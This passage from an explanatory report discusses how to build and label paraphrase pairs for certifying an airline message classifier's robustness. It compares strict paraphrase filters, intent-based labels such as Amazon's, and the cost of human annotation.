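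Training a filter on strict human labels helps, but more than half of the pairs it selects can still fail the rule it was trained to apply. Wang and colleagues trained a model on their strict annotations and used it to pick out new GPT-3 pairs without mismatches. The annotators confirmed 47.6% of the pairs it picked, five times the share in the first pool they annotated.

Strict filters also tend to keep the closest rewordings. Nighojkar and Licato trained a language model to do the same task as their human writers. For MRPC sentences, about 60% of its attempts passed the implication test, but only a tenth of those were different enough to have earned a human writer any money. A filter based on implication alone would keep the other nine tenths, which would dominate the training data and make the generator more likely to copy its input.

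### Pairs labelled for the classifier's own task

A strict general rule also rejects pairs that a particular classifier could safely treat as the same. Bhagat and Hovy's *What Is a Paraphrase?* describes 25 classes of approximate paraphrase, each of which relaxes strict equivalence in its own way. Some of these differences may not matter to the airline's system, so instead of asking annotators whether two messages mean the same thing, the airline could ask the narrower question of whether the system should do the same thing in response to both.

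Amazon has used a rule of this kind for voice assistants. *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2022) counts two requests as paraphrases if they have the same intent, such as playing music, and name the same things. Amazon's training data already contained these labels, so software could pair the requests without new annotation. A detector trained on such pairs was right more than 90% of the time. The team then used it to check the outputs of a generator meant to produce requests the assistant would misclassify.

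The labels have to record every detail that matters. In one case that the paper counts as a success, the generator turned "rate this textbook a zero" into "give this textbook a three". Both are requests to rate a book, so a classifier that only identifies the intent should treat them alike, but a system that stores the rating should distinguish them. For the airline, the labels would need to include the action, the day, the departure city and the destination.

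Two messages need more than a shared label to be a useful pair. If every cancellation request could pair with every other one, the generator might learn to turn any of them into any other. The perturbation set would then approach the whole class, and hardly any classifier could be certified over it. A better approach would be to show writers a real message, ask them to reword it, and have other people label the result. The airline could borrow the payment scheme from the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task and pay more for rewordings that look less like the original. Replacing the implication network with human task labels would also stop writers from earning money through the network's mistakes.

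The cost of this would not be unreasonable for a system that needs a guarantee. Wang and colleagues paid four native speakers about $24,000 over five weeks to mark mismatches in roughly 30,000 pairs, or about 80 cents a pair. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would cost about $8,000. Only one person checked most of their training pairs, so having a second person check every pair would roughly double the cost. The writers would also need to be paid, and the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task offered its writers up to a dollar per sentence.

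The larger problem is that the pairs suit only one task. If the airline later wants a classifier that decides who gets a refund, a rewording that drops "my mother is in hospital" may change the correct decision, and people will have to label the pairs again. The airline could reuse most of the work if labelers recorded the details of each message separately, instead of a single yes or no for each pair.
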